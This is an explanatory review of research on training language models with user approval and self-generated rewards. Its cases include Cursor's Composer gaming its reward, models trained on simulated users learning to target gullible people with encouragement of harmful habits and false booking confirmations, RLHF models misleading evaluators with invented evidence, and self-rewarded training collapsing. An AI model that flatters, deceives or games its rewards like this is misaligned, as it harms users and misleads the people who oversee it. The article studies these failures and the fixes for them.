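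The other hack was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant Composer could always gain by asking more. The share of answers that contained edits began falling steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function until the share stabilised, though Jackson and colleagues don't explain what they changed.

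This hack could also have raised one of the measures in the A/B test, the share of edits that persist. Suppose a model makes an edit for each of 100 requests, 80 easy and 20 risky, and users keep 76 of the easy edits and 10 of the risky ones, or 86% overall. If the model instead asks a question in place of half the risky edits, it makes 90 edits and users keep 81 of them, or 90%. The share rises, but users get five fewer edits they wanted to keep. There is no evidence that this happened in Cursor's test, but Jackson and colleagues don't report how often each version made an edit, which would help to rule it out.

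#### Do real users make reward hacks harder?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, because every step between the user's reaction and the reward can have a loophole. But they argue that the hacking is more likely to be caught, because people trying to get work done will object to it, while in a simulation it just raises the score.

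Training on live users doesn't reward a model for tricks that work only in a simulated environment. Federico Cassano, a researcher at Cursor, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and try tricks in it that they don't use in production. Cursor also reports that reward hacking appeared when it trained Composer 2.5 on large numbers of synthetic tasks, with software tests as the reward.

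However, users aren't known to have caught either of the hacks in Composer. Cursor's own monitoring revealed the needless questions, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how they found the broken tool calls. Both hacks may well have annoyed users, but this didn't penalize the model enough to stop either one. The argument also assumes that the reward "truly captures what users want", and the hacks happened because it didn't. In OpenAI's case, users saw the flattering answers and, on the whole, rated them well.

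Live users probably protect against faults that they notice and dislike, if their reaction affects the reward. They protect much less against a security hole that somebody discovers six months later, because Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit. The benchmarks might catch some of these faults, but only if they test for them, and OpenAI's tests before release didn't measure sycophancy. To test Cursor's claim properly, someone would need to compare how often hacks appear, and how long they last, in live and simulated training. Jackson and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

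### A shopping assistant trained on purchases

A purchase seems like a better signal than a thumbs-up, because people don't usually spend money to be polite. Zhang, Mao and colleagues tested this in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (August 2026), using logs from Jingyan, a shopping assistant on JD.com. They trained Qwen3-8B on some of the logs and tested it on others. Unlike OpenAI and Cursor, they didn't release the trained model to users.

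For the first stage, they took 7,001 conversations that ended in a purchase and set 698 of them aside for testing. The model saw the shopper's profile, the conversation and the products that a search had returned, then wrote a reply and a ranked list of recommendations. If the product the shopper had actually bought was in position k, the reward was

1 / log₂(k + 1)

The reward was 1 if the product ranked first, 0.63 if it ranked second and 0.29 if it ranked tenth. It was 0 if the product was missing from the top ten, and −1 if the answer broke the required format. The model wrote five answers for each prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the five, a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

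The second stage used what shoppers wrote next, much as SDPO does. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, first sorted the follow-ups and wrote out what each shopper seemed to want. It later judged whether the trained model's new answers dealt with the problems.

| Training | Bought product ranked first | Bought product in top ten | Problems resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 61.0% | 55% |
| Imitation of selected logs | 28.7% | 60.3% | 41% |
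| Purchases | 41.1% | 85.7% | 57% |
| Follow-ups | 27.8% | 59.6% | 60% |
| Purchases, then follow-ups | 42.1% | 89.1% | 60% |

Training on purchases made the model much better at predicting purchases. The gain in first-place rankings was more than five standard errors, and it almost disappeared when the researchers removed the ranking reward and kept only the penalty for bad formatting. Training on follow-ups barely improved the rankings but helped the model deal with shoppers' problems. That gain was smaller, at about two standard errors, and it depends on DeepSeek's judgement.

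One published example is a reason to be careful with that judgement. A shopper wanted an outfit that could arrive the same day, and the original assistant recommended several that would arrive the next day. The trained model told the shopper it had checked for fast delivery, and DeepSeek marked the problem as resolved. But two of the three brands it recommended were ones the original assistant had listed as arriving the next day. The trained model may have recommended different products from those brands, but the example doesn't confirm that any of them could arrive on time.

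In the same example, the researchers interpret silence in an unusual way. The shopper neither replied nor bought anything, and they describe this as "a complete rejection of the recommendation", although a shopper who leaves may just want to think about it. In the tangram game, by contrast, the labelling model treated a lack of correction as approval.

#### What a purchase shows

A purchase shows that someone wanted a product enough to pay for it, given what they knew, but not that the product was good, that it was the best choice, or that the shopper kept it. In one example, a shopper looking for a friend's birthday present chose a preserved-rose flower box from 56 candidates. The trained model ranked the box first, while the untrained model recommended mostly skincare. The trained model predicted the shopper's choice better, but the friend might have preferred the skincare.

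The reward also came only from conversations that ended in a purchase, so the model had no examples in which the best advice was to buy nothing, and it couldn't be rewarded for giving that advice. Since Jingyan had already influenced what people bought, some of what the model learned may just reflect what Jingyan already tended to recommend.

One advantage of training on logs is that the shopper had already decided, so the model couldn't raise its reward by persuading anyone. If JD.com trained on new purchases as they happened, a false promise of same-day delivery could lead to a sale, and training would reinforce the promise. Some of these cases would show up later as returns or complaints, but this reward didn't include either.

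### What users knew when they reacted

| Signal | What the user had seen | What the user usually couldn't know yet |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up in ChatGPT | The answer | Whether it was right, or whether following it would turn out well |
| Kept edit or follow-up in Cursor | The code, and often what it did when run | Whether it contained a hidden bug or would be hard to maintain |
| Purchase on JD.com | The product's description and price | Whether the product was any good |

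Cursor's signal is probably the closest to ground truth, because programmers can run code before they decide whether to keep it. A ChatGPT user can sometimes check an answer too, but someone who asks for relationship advice can judge it by little except how it sounds, so flattery is more likely to work. Shoppers are somewhere in between, because they can compare prices and descriptions but can't try the product.

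Waiting longer would make all three signals more informative. A developer could check whether the code was still there after a month or whether the shopper returned the product. Similarly, Jackson and colleagues expect that as coding models take on longer tasks, users will give feedback less often but on a finished result. But waiting would also give developers less data and delay it, so a harmful update could stay in use longer before anyone noticed.

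### On what terms do developers train on chats?

OpenAI may train on what individuals write in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* says the setting that allows this is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI doesn't train on temporary chats, and it trains on business customers' data only if they agree.

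When users who have opted out of training give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. This adds to the bias in who replies, because the ordinary chats OpenAI can use from these users are the ones they felt strongly enough to rate.

Anthropic introduced similar terms for its Claude models in 2025. Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, which doesn't cover commercial services, users on the Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether to allow training. Anthropic keeps their data for up to five years if they allow it and for 30 days if they don't, and keeps any feedback they submit for five years. Anthropic presents the change as giving users a choice, but *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) points out that the company previously trained only on data from people who had switched the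 setting on. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Claude · Claude.ai Terms of Service*, opting out doesn't cover feedback or conversations flagged for safety review.

These terms let the companies train on conversations, but it isn't clear from them whether the companies use users' reactions as rewards. Some of the conversations go to paid reviewers instead. Báo Gia Lai's *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*, a Vietnamese report on a 404 Media investigation, describes reviewers who read real ChatGPT conversations and score the answers from 1 to 7. OpenAI's guidelines for these reviewers discourage excessive flattery. Google and Anthropic also have people review some users' conversations. Reviewers have no reason to enjoy flattery directed at the user, but they may also know less than the user about what the user wanted.

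## Why does training on approval teach a model to please, and sometimes to deceive?

OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o and the needless questions from Cursor's Composer have the same cause. Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward, regardless of why it was rewarded. When the reward is a user's approval, a better answer usually raises it, but so can other things that change what the user believes, feels or notices. For example, users who are told that their tax return is in order are pleased even if it contains a mistake, until they find out about the mistake.

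Training on approval can teach a model to deceive even if nobody intends it. A model that writes thousands of answers will sometimes leave a user with a false impression by chance. If those answers get better ratings than honest ones, training makes similar answers more common. The resulting behavior is deceptive in its effect on users, whether or not anything in the model resembles an intention.

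Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, call users gameable if harmful tactics can win their approval. They give four reasons why some real users might be:

- People like agreement. Someone who has already decided to quit a job may rate encouragement above a list of risks.
- Ratings come early. The user rates the advice today, and the harm may take months to appear.
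- Users see only part of what a model does. When an assistant books a flight, the user reads its message but usually not its exchange with the booking system, so a false confirmation looks exactly like a true one.
- Some people give dishonest ratings to push a model towards harmful behaviour. Researchers have shown that a single user's ratings can implant false claims in a model tuned on them.

Paid annotators have some of these weaknesses too. But a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, and memory features add notes from earlier conversations. Training on users' ratings can therefore teach a model to treat different people differently.

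### Why a small minority is enough

Suppose honest answers please 60% of all users. Flattery pleases 90% of a susceptible 2%, but only 55% of everyone else.

| What the model does | Approval from the susceptible 2% | Approval from the other 98% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest answers | 90% × 0 + 60% = 60% | 60% | 60.0% |
| Flatters everyone | 90% | 55% | 55.7% |
| Flatters only the susceptible | 90% | 60% | 60.6% |

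(The 90% doesn't affect the top row, because nobody there is flattered.) The policy that earns the highest ratings is to flatter susceptible users and be honest with the rest. A developer who compared only honesty for everyone with flattery for everyone would miss this and conclude that users' ratings discourage flattery.

The small size of the minority gives little protection. In the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, the best policy for each prompt depends only on the rewards for answers to that prompt, so the 2% share doesn't affect it. Suppose the starting model flatters 1% of the time and β is 0.1. For a susceptible user, flattery's reward is 0.3 higher, which multiplies its odds by exp(3), or about 20, and raises its probability to 17%. For everyone else, the probability falls to 0.6%. In practice, a smaller share gives training fewer examples to learn from, but a service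 with millions of users will still have plenty.

The model does need some way to tell users apart, though not a very accurate one. If a fraction q of the users who show some sign are susceptible, flattering all of them pays when

0.9q + 0.55(1 − q) > 0.6

which means q must be above one in seven. A turn of phrase that raises the chance of susceptibility from 2% to 15% would be enough.

An A/B test of the kind OpenAI used would not detect this. The developer would see approval rise from 60.0% to 60.6%. With about 53,000 ratings for each version, that rise would be twice its standard error, so it would look like a small but reliable improvement.

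### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether training produces such policies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers, and put it through a simulated loop of deployment and retraining.

In each round, the current model talked to 160 new simulated users per scenario. Another language model played the user and rated the conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then updated the model with KTO. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. The four groups of scenarios had about 128,000 different openings in total.

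| Setting | What the simulated user wanted | What the trained model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | A flight, room, table or ticket, using a tool that always failed | Claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something risky | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
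| Politics | An opinion on a contested subject | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of selling medicine from work, and the trained model called the plan clever.

This surprised the researchers, because the starting model behaved well in nearly all the settings and the method finds new behaviour only by random sampling. They suggest that KTO is good at picking up small differences between acceptable answers. If a slightly more encouraging answer gets a slightly better rating, the next round starts from a more encouraging model.

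The same thing happened with three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Some of what the models learned carried over to new settings. For example, a model trained only in the advice setting also made false claims about bookings.

#### Finding the susceptible users

At first every simulated user was gameable. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people value hard truths, so Williams and colleagues made most of the therapy users respond well to honest advice. The model could read notes about each user, which described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

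Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. This policy scores 60.6% in the invented example.

The word "gullible" might have made targeting too easy, so the researchers tried other cues, this time with half of the users gameable. In one version, the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target gameable users even faster. The researchers suspect that describing a user as gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful, which slows its discovery of harmful answers. The result suggests that a developer can't prevent targeting just by removing sensitive traits from the notes about a user, because any detail that correlates with generous ratings can serve as a cue instead.

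In another version, the users' openings were identical, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others. Because it sometimes mistook one kind of user for the other, it harmed some users whose own ratings would have discouraged the behavior.

#### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The sycophancy tests check whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one, and whether it praises a poem or argument more when the user claims to like it. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the starting model.

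This makes sense if the harmful behaviour depends on a cue, because a general test is unlikely to contain that cue. The researchers compare the effect to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Normally an attacker plants a backdoor, but here ordinary training on ratings created one. A better test would use conversations like those in the training data, but usually only the developer has that data.

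Reading the model's reasoning might not help either. When the researchers asked a trained therapy model to reason privately before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although training had never rewarded the reasoning. They had to use a very insistent prompt to get detailed reasons, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer, so this is weak evidence about what causes the behaviour. It does show that well-meaning reasoning can accompany harmful advice.

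#### Fixes that worked in some settings and backfired in others

To keep the model harmless while it learned from users, Williams and colleagues mixed in existing safety data, which made up as much as 75% of the training set. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the fix had worked.

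They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the versions they tried was best in every case, and the filter failed in two ways.

- In therapy and politics, the filter recognised most of the harmful answers, yet the model still learned to give them. The borderline answers that passed were enough to teach it that more encouragement, or more agreement, earned better ratings.
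- In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to raise doubts about the trip, for example by mentioning the weather, and the filter often let this through. Its instructions had said explicitly that hiding an error from the user was deception.

In the booking setting, the change may have made the problem worse, because a traveller will eventually discover a false confirmation but may never suspect that a remark about the weather hid a tool failure. In the therapy and politics settings, the same filter would probably have been more useful for checking the finished model's answers before users saw them.

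#### How realistic was it?

All the ratings in these experiments came from simulated users. The booking tool failed every time, and users who took a harmful risk in the advice setting were happy with the result, which raised their later ratings. The researchers concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. But they argue that a small minority of real users probably do give feedback like this, and that their 2% result shows a small minority is enough.

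This evidence supports the claim that training can teach a model to find and exploit such users, but doesn't show how often this happens in real products. Live ratings are much noisier than a language model's scores, and companies combine those ratings with other rewards. The experiments also relied on short conversations. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to 10 turns, training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm.

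### Do other models behave the same way?

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated the therapy, advice and politics settings with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. It trained them using GRPO on simulated users, half of whom were gameable, and measured how much more harmful each model became with gameable users than with the others.

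They compared this with model size using Spearman's correlation, which is +1 if larger models always target more and −1 if they always target less.

| Setting | Correlation between size and targeting |
|---|---|
| Therapy | −0.84 |
| Advice | +0.81 |
| Politics | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer in therapy and more harmful in the other two settings. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled therapy. Telling the model that it was a therapist removed the positive correlation between size and harm. It came close to the correlation in therapy only after they also described users' vulnerability openly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to be more careful when the prompt makes the danger plain, but they are also better at noticing from a user's tone that the user wants approval. A general-purpose chatbot usually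 has only the tone to judge from, since few users say that they are easily influenced.

Safety training did help. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it targeted gameable therapy users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat versions of the same size did so little or not at all. However, a model's behaviour before training on ratings poorly predicted what it would learn. The 4-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5 all started with no targeting in therapy, but the 4-billion version ended up worse than the two smallest versions. Most safety benchmarks were also poor predictors. The exception was a sycophancy test, which was a strong predictor only in the advice setting.

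Eshuijs and colleagues also found that models could earn good ratings harmlessly, even from gameable users. In therapy and advice, simulated users rated answers higher when these included questions for them. Some of the larger models got high ratings in therapy while giving little harmful encouragement.

The training method may matter too. GRPO learns from differences between a few answers to one prompt, so it mostly reinforces what the model already tends to say to that user. Williams and colleagues picked the most extreme ratings from a large pool, which gives rare successes more influence. If three of 160 users (2%) are susceptible and all three give top ratings, they supply nearly a third of the ten positive examples.

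These models are no newer than Llama-3, so the study is better evidence of how models differ than of how current ones behave. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) used the somewhat newer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in a similar KTO loop and found that honesty fell substantially when nearly 40% of the simulated feedback was biased. This finding is compatible with the 2% result because it concerns the model's honesty in general, not its treatment of a few identifiable users. In the invented example, flattering everyone raises average approval only if more than one user in seven is susceptible, while flattering only the susceptible users raises it however few there are.

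*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) lists more recent attempts at a remedy, including rewards aimed specifically at deception and signals from a model's monitoring of itself. The experiments on Llama, Gemma and Qwen all used simulated users and fairly small models, and Eshuijs and colleagues say it is an open question whether the pattern they found holds for the largest models.

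### Can training mislead people who are trying to find the truth?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real people and paid them more for correct judgements. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a short program, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

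The models trained on substitutes for these people's verdicts, not on the verdicts themselves. For the stories, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, which roughly imitates how the students checked code.

| Task and reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
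|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The student evaluators spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests of their own, so they hadn't become lazier.

After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. One argument included made-up statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The models' wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Some passed every test a student wrote but failed many of the tests in the full set.

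#### A dispute about the evidence

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that flaws in the set-up may explain much of this. (Carroll was also a lead author of the experiments with simulated users.) They found that the training code cut each story to a few hundred tokens, though the average story has about 5,000. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the story at all. Since neither the model nor its reward model could find the right answer, the model could learn little except how to sound convincing.

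Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three experiments, the one with general preferences. They used the newer Llama 3.1, supplied the full stories and let the model reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they restored the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They don't count this second result as reward hacking because accuracy didn't fall. But if the reward rises while accuracy stays near chance, training is rewarding something other than right answers.

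According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that human evaluators often have limited information in practice, and that judges in the earlier work they built on hadn't seen the full story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, and that the original paper never mentions these limits. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the programming experiment, but they found that its code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of solutions, which could have encouraged the dense, unreadable style.

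The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training with paid annotators makes models misleading. Still, the original experiment shows what can happen when a judge can't check the facts, as many real users can't. The rerun also gives a reason for optimism, because a model that can find the right answer may learn to give it if the judge has the facts too. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, the model's answers became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

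### Asking for the rating later

A developer could also change when users give their ratings. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing evaluators the consequences of following the model's advice before asking them for a rating. Waiting for real consequences is slow, and some of them would be harmful, so a language model simulates them.

Their main experiment simulates a shop, where a customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot knows the features of three products. The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement. For a suitable product, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,000 when an $800 product would meet the requirement gets 0.8.

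Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution, but the chatbot claims that one does, and the customer is 90% sure the claim is true. If a suitable purchase would be worth 1, the customer expects a utility of

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

The actual utility is −1. If the customer rates the chatbot straight away, the rating reflects the 0.8 that the chatbot's claim created, which is higher than the 0 for an honest answer that leads to no purchase. If the customer rates it after getting the television, the rating reflects the −1, so the honest answer scores higher.

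Liang and colleagues call these two quantities foresight value and hindsight value. Both are calculated similarly, but foresight value uses the customer's beliefs about the product, while hindsight value uses the simulator's. A false claim by the chatbot can change the customer's beliefs, but not those of a simulator that never reads the conversation. The researchers argue that this removes the reason to mislead, even when the chatbot's own model is the simulator.

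When Llama-2-7B was trained on immediate ratings, its satisfaction scores rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero. When the ratings came after the simulated outcome, both rose and utility became positive. Llama-3-8B showed the same contrast when it recommended restaurants and university courses. In training, another language model played the customer and gave the ratings, but Liang and colleagues also ran an online study with people, who made better choices and were more satisfied when they used the model trained on ratings given after the outcome.

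Models trained on immediate ratings also did worse than their starting models on tests that included truthfulness and sycophancy, although the training conversations were only about products. The hindsight versions consistently did better than the alternatives.

These results come from a setting where a table lists every product's features, so the simulator can work out whether a purchase was a mistake. When a person asks whether to confront a colleague, there is no such table, and the simulator would have to estimate the outcome. If it consistently overestimated how well confrontations turn out, training would favour advice to confront, even though the chatbot couldn't change those estimates through anything it said.

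Delayed ratings help most with harm that takes time to appear and with actions that users can't see at first. They do less about people who rate dishonestly, since those people can lie later as well. Waiting also doesn't always change an honest user's rating. In the booking assistant example, a traveller who arrives at the airport without a ticket will rate the false confirmation very differently than they would have at the time, but one whom the assistant talked out of the trip won't run into any such evidence and may still be grateful for the warning about the weather.

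## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

Most of the rewards discussed so far depend on a user's reaction, or on a prediction or simulation of one. Researchers have also trained models without users, on self-generated rewards that depend only on the model's own outputs. The model then has no user to flatter, but these rewards measure how consistent or confident it is, and it can be both while giving wrong answers.

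The simplest self-generated reward is a vote. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, call their version Self-Rewarded Training (SRT). It repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of questions without their answers.
2. Have the current model write several solutions to each question.
3. Treat the most common final answer to each question as the right one.
4. Give a reward of 1 to solutions that end in that answer and 0 to the rest, then update the weights once.

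Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on 16 questions at a time, with 32 solutions to each. Their update rule compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the other 31. If 20 solutions give the same answer, each of them gets a weight of 1 − 19/31 = +0.39, and each of the other 12 gets −20/31 = −0.65. If all 32 agree, every weight is zero, so the model learns nothing from that question.

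The method assumes that the most common answer is right more often than a single answer is. This is plausible in mathematics, where correct solutions to a problem all end in the same number while mistakes lead to many different ones. The answers also have to be easy to compare, so voting works for a number or a date, but not for a draft email.

### Rewarding confidence

Other methods reward confidence instead of agreement, and need only one solution at a time. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compare several of them. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which normally means checking answers against ground truth.) One reward, self-certainty, is

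r = average over tokens of KL( U ‖ π )

where π is the model's distribution over the next token and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The reward is zero if the model has no idea what comes next, and grows as it concentrates its probability on a few tokens.

An entropy reward uses a different measure of uncertainty:

r = − average over tokens of H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(v) · log π(v)

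The entropy H is 0.69 if the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and 0.06 if it gives one of them 99%. A third option is to reward the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

### Why the leading answer takes over

He and colleagues work out where voting leads from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, which scales each answer's probability by exp(reward/β). The majority answer has a reward of 1 and all others have 0, so if the majority answer starts with probability p, its new probability is

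p · exp(1/β) / ( p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p )

In other words, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β), whether or not it is right.

Suppose a model gives the British tax deadline as 5 April 50% of the time and as 31 January, the correct date, 40% of the time. If β is 1, the odds that it answers 5 April grow by a factor of 2.72 each round.

| Answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
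|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 April (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 31 January (right) | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

He and colleagues call this process sharpening. They prove that the majority answer's probability approaches 1, assuming that the same answer wins every vote and each update makes it more likely. Real training takes only one small step after each vote, so it sharpens the model more slowly than the table shows.

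The first assumption can fail early on. When each vote uses 32 samples, an answer with probability 0.40 beats one with probability 0.50 in about a quarter of votes. A few lucky votes could put 31 January ahead, and training would then reinforce that answer instead. Bad luck could also turn the model against a right answer that started with a narrow lead.

The table also uses a KL penalty measured from the latest version of the model. If the penalty were measured from the original model, the wrong date's probability would stop rising at 0.73. But that limit depends on the penalty's weight, β, which Shafayat and colleagues set to 0.001, far too low to stop a model from becoming almost certain.

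### How accuracy can still rise

Voting can't correct a wrong majority on a single question by this process, but it can still raise accuracy over many questions. Suppose the majority answer is right on 60% of problems, where the right answer has a probability of 0.5. On the other 40%, the majority answer is wrong at 0.5 and the right answer has 0.4. At first, the accuracy of a single answer is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 46%

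With β at 1, it climbs to 52%, 57% and 59% over three rounds and ends at 60%. The model gains more on the first group than it loses on the second, because the right answers in the second group had less probability to lose.

A developer could have had 60% accuracy from the start by taking a vote among many answers. Training makes a single answer as good as the vote, which saves a lot of computing time, but the vote doesn't improve. If the majority were right on only 30% of problems, accuracy would fall from 43% to 30%. The reward would rise from 0.5 towards 1 in both cases, so a developer who saw only the reward couldn't tell whether accuracy had risen or fallen.

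He et al. looked for this pattern by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using a confidence reward. On 22 of them, training only increased the model's confidence in the answer it already preferred. The model's answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

### Gains followed by collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on other competition problems. With each training set, SRT's peak accuracy was roughly double the original model's. With 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, or 919 from past American competitions, SRT did about as well as training on the correct answers.

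The result was different on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did when the model was trained on the right answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the accuracy that training on the right answers eventually reached, then fell sharply while the reward jumped. After 1,200 updates, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer 1. Accuracy also collapsed on the MATH problems when the researchers trained the model on them for more than two passes.

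The collapse depends on all problems sharing the same weights. If training sharpened the model's answers to each problem separately, accuracy would stay at the level of the vote. A model that answers 1 to everything always agrees with itself, so it gets the maximum reward without solving anything. Shafayat and colleagues argue that training will tend towards this solution if it is easier to learn than the mathematics.

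Hard problems probably help start such a habit. If a model can't solve a problem, its 32 attempts may produce 30 different answers, with "1" appearing three times. "1" then wins the vote with under a tenth of the samples, and the update makes it slightly more likely on other problems too.

#### Other rewards fail differently

He et al. compared five self-generated rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. Early in training, the majority-vote reward matched or beat training on the correct answers. They also varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of solutions per problem. Nearly every version eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings led to collapse after about 1,000 updates.

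| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole answer | Answers became too short |
| Entropy, in two versions | Answers filled up with repetition |

The last two failures follow from the formulas. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a total probability of 0.35 and a 100-token answer has less than 0.0001, so the model can raise its reward by writing less. Entropy rewards are averaged over tokens, which removes the advantage of short answers but favors predictable text. Suppose a 100-token solution has an average entropy of 0.5 and the model adds 400 repetitive tokens with an entropy of 0.01 each. The average falls to about 0.11, so the reward rises even though the solution is no better.

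### Why small datasets are safer

Collapse seems to require a large supply of problems. He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 updates on random subsets of DAPO, ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems. Accuracy stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the model learned to raise the reward in ways that lowered accuracy. When they repeated the runs with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

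Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model soon settles on one answer to each problem in a small set. Every solution then gets the same reward, so training stops changing the model. A large set keeps supplying problems to which the model still gives different answers, so it can always gain more reward by becoming more consistent in general. He and colleagues suggest that small sets cause only local changes in the model's behaviour. After 600 updates, their model had indeed moved less from its starting point with 32 problems (a KL divergence of 0.057) than with 512 (roughly twice that).

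This makes voting more suitable for test-time training, in which a model trains on the questions it has to answer, without seeing the correct answers. In a study by He and colleagues, this kind of training on 40 competition problems improved accuracy on both those problems and a separate competition, and the gains lasted. Shafayat and colleagues used a stricter test, comparing the accuracy of a vote before and after test-time training, and found only a limited gain.

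A stable model can still be wrong. If the 32 problems included the tax deadline, the model might settle on 5 April and never change its answer, while its accuracy elsewhere stayed the same or improved.

### Can wrong votes improve a model?

He and colleagues tested an extreme case by choosing 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. In a few early training updates, one or two of the votes matched the right answer, and none did after the first 100 updates. The model still improved on two competitions that weren't in the training set.

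In another experiment, the model trained on one problem at a time, using six problems where the highest reward mostly went to a wrong solution. Its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right, but these were the same two it had already corrected when it trained on them directly. The experiment therefore shows that training on one problem can correct the answer to another, but not how common this is.

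Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each update adds up the changes from every problem in a batch and applies the total to the shared weights. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own problem, and the effect of wrong labels depends on whether those in a batch push the weights in the same direction.

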